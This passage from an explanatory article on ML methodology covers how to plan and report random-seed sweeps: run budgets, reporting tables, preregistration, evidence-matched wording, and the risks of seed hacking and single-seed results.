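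The laboratory could instead train a 7-billion-weight model for 90% of its course and finish the training in 11 different ways. For the same cost, this gives more runs than the medium plan, with a model more than twice the size. However, the 11 models would have less than a fifth of the disagreement expected from independent runs, and if they all failed, the cause could be bad luck in the part of training they shared.

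A mixture of model sizes is better than any of these plans for learning how the success rate changes with size. The same budget covers 200 runs with 500 million weights, 25 with 1 billion and six with 2 billion, all together. The 200 small runs would measure the rate, the 25 would test whether it changes, and the six could reveal a large departure from the trend. A laboratory already planning to train the 10-billion-weight model could add 40 small runs using a tenth as much compute. If none of the 40 showed a harmful behaviour, the rate among such small models would be below about 7%. If even one did, the laboratory would have a specific behaviour to test for in the large model.

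## How should a seed sweep be reported, and what wording does it justify?

A report of a seed sweep should let readers count the successes themselves, and its wording should be no stronger than that count allows. One confirmed success supports saying that a network "can" generalise, and a success rate with a confidence interval supports "usually" or "rarely". A sweep with no successes supports only an upper limit on the success rate.

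### What to report

| What to report | Why readers need it |
|---|---|
| The network design, data, settings, software and hardware | A success rate applies to only one setup |
| Which random choices varied, and which runs shared any of them | Runs with the same parent model or starting weights may count for less than independent ones |
| The number of runs, and the reason for that number | It shows what the sweep could have missed, and whether the results influenced when it stopped |
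| The success threshold, and when the researchers set it | A threshold chosen after seeing the scores can give almost any rate |
| The score of every run, including crashed ones | Readers can look for separate groups and apply their own threshold |
| The number of successes with a confidence interval | A rate of 1% could come from one success in 100 runs or 100 in 10,000 |
| A plot of all the scores, as well as the average | A rare success barely moves the average |
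| The number of successes at a lower and a higher threshold | It shows whether the result depends on the exact cut-off |
| A retest of any rare success on new test items | The highest score in a large sweep may be lucky |

None of this requires more training runs, and it can fit in a short paragraph. Here is an invented example:

> We trained 300 networks, each with its own starting weights and data order, to have a 95% chance of seeing an outcome that occurs in 1% of runs. Before training, we defined success as 90% accuracy on 2,000 long sums. Three networks succeeded (1.0%, 95% interval 0.2–2.9%), and all three passed again on 2,000 new sums. Four would have passed at 80% and two at 95%. Training diverged in two runs, which we count as failures. The appendix lists all the settings and plots all 300 scores.

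Krishnamachari notes that reviewers often ask how many seeds a researcher ran and why they chose that number, and suggests at least ten. But a general minimum doesn't justify the choice for a particular study, since ten runs would miss an outcome that occurs in 1% of runs about 90% of the time. A fixed budget is a good reason for choosing a number, because it doesn't depend on the results.

Researchers should decide how to treat crashed runs before the sweep starts. Krishnamachari advises them never to exclude a run because of its score, to report how many runs they excluded, and to give the result with and without those runs. A run whose loss diverged counts as a failure of the setup. If a power cut ended the run, it gives no information about the setup, and the researcher can repeat it. When that is impossible, the report can give the success rate with the lost runs all counted as failures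 and with them all counted as successes. For example, if 100 runs were planned, three succeeded and five were lost to a power cut, the success rate would have been between 3% and 8%.

Dropping poor performers is harder to justify for neural networks than for animals. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* points out that researchers who time rats in mazes commonly exclude the worst ones, partly because they know of genes that cause poor performance. Researchers who train networks have no comparable knowledge.

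### Listing every run in a small sweep

A sweep of only three to six runs per method can still be reported well. Sumit, Ul Haque and Sadeque (2026), in *Below the Noise Floor*, studied distillation, which trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". Their student had to choose which of two to four software functions fitted a user's request, mostly about healthcare or insurance. They compared ordinary training on correct answers with seven methods that added something to it, and listed the test accuracy of every run:

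| What the method added | Accuracy of each run (%) | Runs below 55% |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 87.4, 85.6, 75.7, 85.6, 83.8, 77.5 | 0 of 6 |
| Teacher's scores, introduced late in training | 85.6, 81.1, 83.8, 79.3 | 0 of 4 |
| Teacher's ranking only | 83.8, 77.5, 77.5, 84.7 | 0 of 4 |
| Teacher's scores and paraphrase matching | 85.6, 75.7, 70.3, 81.1 | 0 of 4 |
| Teacher's scores, weighted by its confidence | 74.8, 64.9, 67.6, 88.3 | 0 of 4 |
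| Paraphrase matching only | 77.5, 80.2, 52.3, 85.6, 82.9 | 1 of 5 |
| Teacher's scores throughout | 81.1, 82.0, 48.7, 31.5, 62.2 | 2 of 5 |
| Teacher's scores, only where it was right | 86.5, 83.8, 0.9 | 1 of 3 |

Sumit and colleagues define a collapse as a score below 55%, and by that definition three of the seven methods collapsed at least once. Because they list every score, readers can check how much this count depends on the threshold. It would be two at a threshold of 50% and four at 65%.

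The individual scores are also much clearer than the usual mean and standard deviation. For the last method, these are 57.1 ± 48.7%, a range that extends to 106%. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, warns authors in its 2026 checklist against symmetric error bars that extend to impossible values. The three scores show that two runs did well and one failed almost completely.

Sumit and colleagues then read the failed model's answers. In 107 of its 110 wrong answers, it wrote some reasoning but stopped before naming a function. The same model scored perfectly on consistency across paraphrased requests, because it failed on all of them in the same way. Anyone who finds a rare outcome should likewise look at what the network did.

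They also retested one of their own results. In single runs on two different sets of requests, adding descriptions of the functions to the prompt had seemed to raise accuracy by 3.78 points. When they repeated the comparison on one set with three seeds, descriptions lowered average accuracy by 2.70 points. They conclude that the data support neither a benefit nor a harm. The listed scores support this conclusion, since the whole drop came from one seed. With the other two, accuracy rose by 0.9 points, or one test question, in one case and fell by the same amount in the other.

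Sumit and colleagues report that they dropped no runs and that seed counts are uneven because they added runs as computing time became available. They gave fewer runs to methods whose early results seemed decisive, including the one that scored 0.9%. Stopping because of a striking failure tends to make the observed failure rate too high, so one in three is a poor estimate of that method's failure rate. The researchers say that three runs show only that this kind of collapse exists.

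### Fixing the rules in advance

Preregistration means publishing the rules of an experiment before seeing its results. Marincat (2026) preregistered a sweep of sixty models in *What You Can't See Is Still What You Learn*. An earlier study had required a median accuracy of 70% and reached 69.88%. Marincat counted that as a failure and ran a new study with fresh seeds and a new set of tasks.

Marincat tested whether a chain of four copies of a small language model handled new combinations of arithmetic operations better if each copy could read only its own instruction. The first copy received a number, the others could each apply an operation, and they passed the result along as a list of numbers. To count as a success, a chain had to reach at least 70% accuracy on new combinations of two operations and on new combinations of three. Some chains also had labels marking which instruction belonged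 to which copy.

| What each copy could read | Successful runs | Median accuracy, two operations | Median accuracy, three operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own instruction | 12 of 12 | 100% | 100% |
| Its own instruction, labelled | 12 of 12 | 100% | 100% |
| All instructions | 0 of 12 | 12% | 8% |
| All instructions, labelled | 0 of 12 | 15% | 14% |
| Its own instruction and filler text, labelled | 7 of 12 | 94% | 95% |

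The last row shows why a report needs the count of successful runs. Five of the twelve runs failed even though the median accuracy was 94%, and four of those five had not even learned the training examples. The count would still be seven at any threshold from 20% to 88%.

The fourth row depends more on the definition of success. Five of those twelve models scored at least 40% on three operations, where guessing would give 6%, but did worse on two others. If Marincat had defined success as at least 40% on only three operations, the count would have been five instead of zero. The definition was public before training, so the results could not have influenced it.

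Marincat published the code and decision rules before generating the seeds. The seeds for the arithmetic operations could not include any used during development. To confirm the main claim, at least 11 of 12 matched pairs had to favour the restricted models by 20 points or more on both tests, and several further conditions had to hold. All 12 pairs met that threshold. The paper reports that other comparisons, meant to explain why the restriction helped, were inconclusive.

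The twelve runs in each condition came from six sets of starting weights, each trained with two data orders, so Marincat grouped runs by starting weights in the supplementary statistics. One test compares the observed result with those expected if the difference between conditions were equally likely to have either sign for each set of weights. Six sets allow 64 combinations of signs, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/64, or 0.031, which the main comparison reached. With filler text, three of the six sets succeeded with one data order and failed with the other, so the starting weights alone did not determine the outcome.

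The paper discloses three problems with how the study was run. Marincat had planned to test the models only after all sixty were trained, but the program tested each one as it finished. After seeing results, Marincat also had to correct the expected number of test items in a file, and some records of checks on the rented machines were lost. These problems probably did not affect the main result, because the number of runs and the rules were already fixed and the smallest advantage in any pair was 39 points. A more serious limit is that all sixty models learned the same twelve operations, so the counts might differ for a different set of operations.

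Preregistration suits a sweep that tests a specific claim. It would not have helped Ramanauskas and Şimşek find their one unusual agent among 512, because they did not know what to look for, but it would suit a follow-up that measures how often such agents occur. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2025), in *Steering a middle ground between two extreme takes*, calls preregistration valuable but would not make it a requirement.

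### Wording that matches the evidence

The table corrects one overclaim of each kind. The first example uses the best of Zhou and colleagues' ten addition runs.

| Evidence | Too strong | Justified |
|---|---|---|
| The best of ten runs scored above 98% on 100-digit sums | "Transformers learn to add 100-digit numbers." | "A Transformer can learn to add 100-digit numbers in this setup. The best of ten runs scored above 98%." |
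| Seven of Marincat's 12 filler-text runs succeeded | "Models with filler text usually generalise." | "Seven of 12 runs generalised (58%, 95% interval 28–85%)." |
| None of four runs collapsed when the teacher's scores came late | "Introducing the teacher late eliminates collapse." | "None of four runs collapsed, so the collapse rate in this setup is probably below 53%." |

"Can" needs only one success that survives a retest and a check for leaked answers.

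"Usually" should mean more than half the time, so the whole confidence interval should lie above 50%. Seven successes in 12 runs don't justify the word, but 12 out of 12 do, with an interval that starts at 74%. Even if each pair of Marincat's runs with the same starting weights counts as one, the interval for six out of six starts at 54%. "Rarely" has no agreed cut-off, so it needs a number beside it, such as "rarely, in 0.67% to 0.83% of runs" for the 50,000-network lookup-table study.

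The distillation paper comes close to the overclaim in the third row when it describes late introduction as "eliminating collapse". A method that collapsed in one run out of five would have a 41% chance of four runs without a collapse, and one that collapsed in one out of three would have a 20% chance. The paper gives a range of 30 to 50%. Sumit and colleagues use this argument to warn that another method with four clean runs may be unstable, but it applies equally to the two methods they recommend.

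Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, stress that failing to find a significant difference between two methods does not show that they perform equally well. To test for equivalence, they recommend choosing in advance the largest difference that would not matter, called the margin. Researchers can then call the methods equivalent if the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies between minus the margin and plus the margin. The interval is 90% because the procedure consists of two one-sided tests, each at the 5% level.

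In an earlier study by Knopov, two methods had average AUROC scores within 0.006 of each other, inside the equivalence margin of 0.01. But the study had only two runs per method, and Knopov and Shvai calculate that such an experiment had about a 3% chance of confirming equivalence. An 80% chance would have taken 12 runs per method, even if the methods were identical. Showing that two success rates are equivalent takes far more runs. If both methods succeed in 10% of runs, it would take roughly 620 runs of each to show that their rates differ by less than five percentage points.

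### Choosing, tuning and fixing the seed

The most obvious misuse of seeds is to train many networks and report only the best. Colas and colleagues note that some reinforcement learning papers report the average of only their best runs. *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* (2025), a paper on training that protects personal data, uses the term "seed hacking" for the related practice of choosing a few unusually good seeds so that a new method appears to beat an old one. The paper compares this to p-hacking, where researchers try many analyses until one is significant, but does not accuse anyone of doing it.

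Deliberately hiding the other runs is misconduct, but the same bias can arise by accident. Picard points out that researchers who keep adjusting a model may be searching for a lucky seed without realising it, and that competing teams may do so collectively. The effect can be substantial on small datasets: in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, Roth (2026) found that picking the best seed raised AUROC by 0.045 on average across many tabular datasets, though the gain vanished once a dataset had about 5,000 rows. Researchers can avoid the problem by using new seeds for the final sweep and reporting how many runs they made during development. NeurIPS already asks authors whether the whole project used more compute than the reported experiments.

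Researchers disagree about whether to tune the seed as they would the learning rate. Bethard considers it safe to try several seeds and keep the network that does best on validation data, which is separate from the training and test data. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* rejects treating the seed as tunable. Whether the practice is justified depends on what the report claims. Someone who needs one good network can reasonably train 20 with different seeds and keep the best, as long as the report says so and gives that network's score on fresh test data. To find rare generalisation this way, they would need out-of-distribution validation data.

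Reporting a single fixed seed is a different mistake. Authors often say that they fix the seed for reproducibility, and publishing it is useful, but the result still comes from one run. Bethard searched a large archive of language-processing research in 2021 and classified 85 papers by how they used seeds:

| Use of seeds | Papers | Bethard's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the best model | 12 | Safe |
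| Combining several models | 13 | Safe |
| Measuring sensitivity to the seed | 12 | Safe |
| Using one fixed seed | 24 | Risky |
| Comparing methods by varying only the seed | 24 | Risky |

More than half the papers were in the risky groups, with no clear improvement over the years. This does not mean that half of them cherry-picked seeds, because the last of these groups contains papers that ran several seeds and compared the results. Bethard objects that the other settings should vary too, but this matters much less for a claim about one fully specified setup.

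Single-seed papers were probably more common than the survey suggests, because it included only papers that mentioned a random seed. Such papers still appear. *Towards Improved Research Methodologies for Industrial AI* (2025) found that none of the earlier work it discussed on one factory-inspection problem showed results from more than one run.

### When a small sweep is enough

One run is enough to support a claim that something is possible. Ben Recht, a computer scientist who objects to the growing list of statistical rules for conference papers, argues in *standard error of what now* (2025) that if a machine solves even one problem from a hard mathematics test, that is interesting in itself, and error bars add little. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* also accepts demonstrations as useful research, but warns against confusing them with studies of how an algorithm behaves. Even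 Recht thinks it is reasonable to check whether a result is stable or varies wildly between runs.

Detecting a large effect also takes few runs. If one method succeeds in all five of its runs and another in none of five, Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.008. Small sweeps can reveal common failures too. Sumit and colleagues' sweep took about 30 GPU-hours and found collapses that a single run per method could easily have missed.

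Three runs can be enough to cast doubt on a claimed improvement. *Phantom Gains* (2026) used 175 problems to test a self-improvement method based on majority votes. With one seed, the model learned to solve 20 new problems and lost the ability to solve 11. With another, it gained 19 and lost 29, and with the third, it gained 18 and lost 24. The paper reports this spread instead of a combined p-value because three seeds are too few to pool.

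Cost is a legitimate reason for a small sweep, and NeurIPS accepts it as a justification for leaving out error bars, but it does not make the evidence stronger. A laboratory that can afford only one run of a large model can publish that run as a demonstration, but it should not describe the result as typical.
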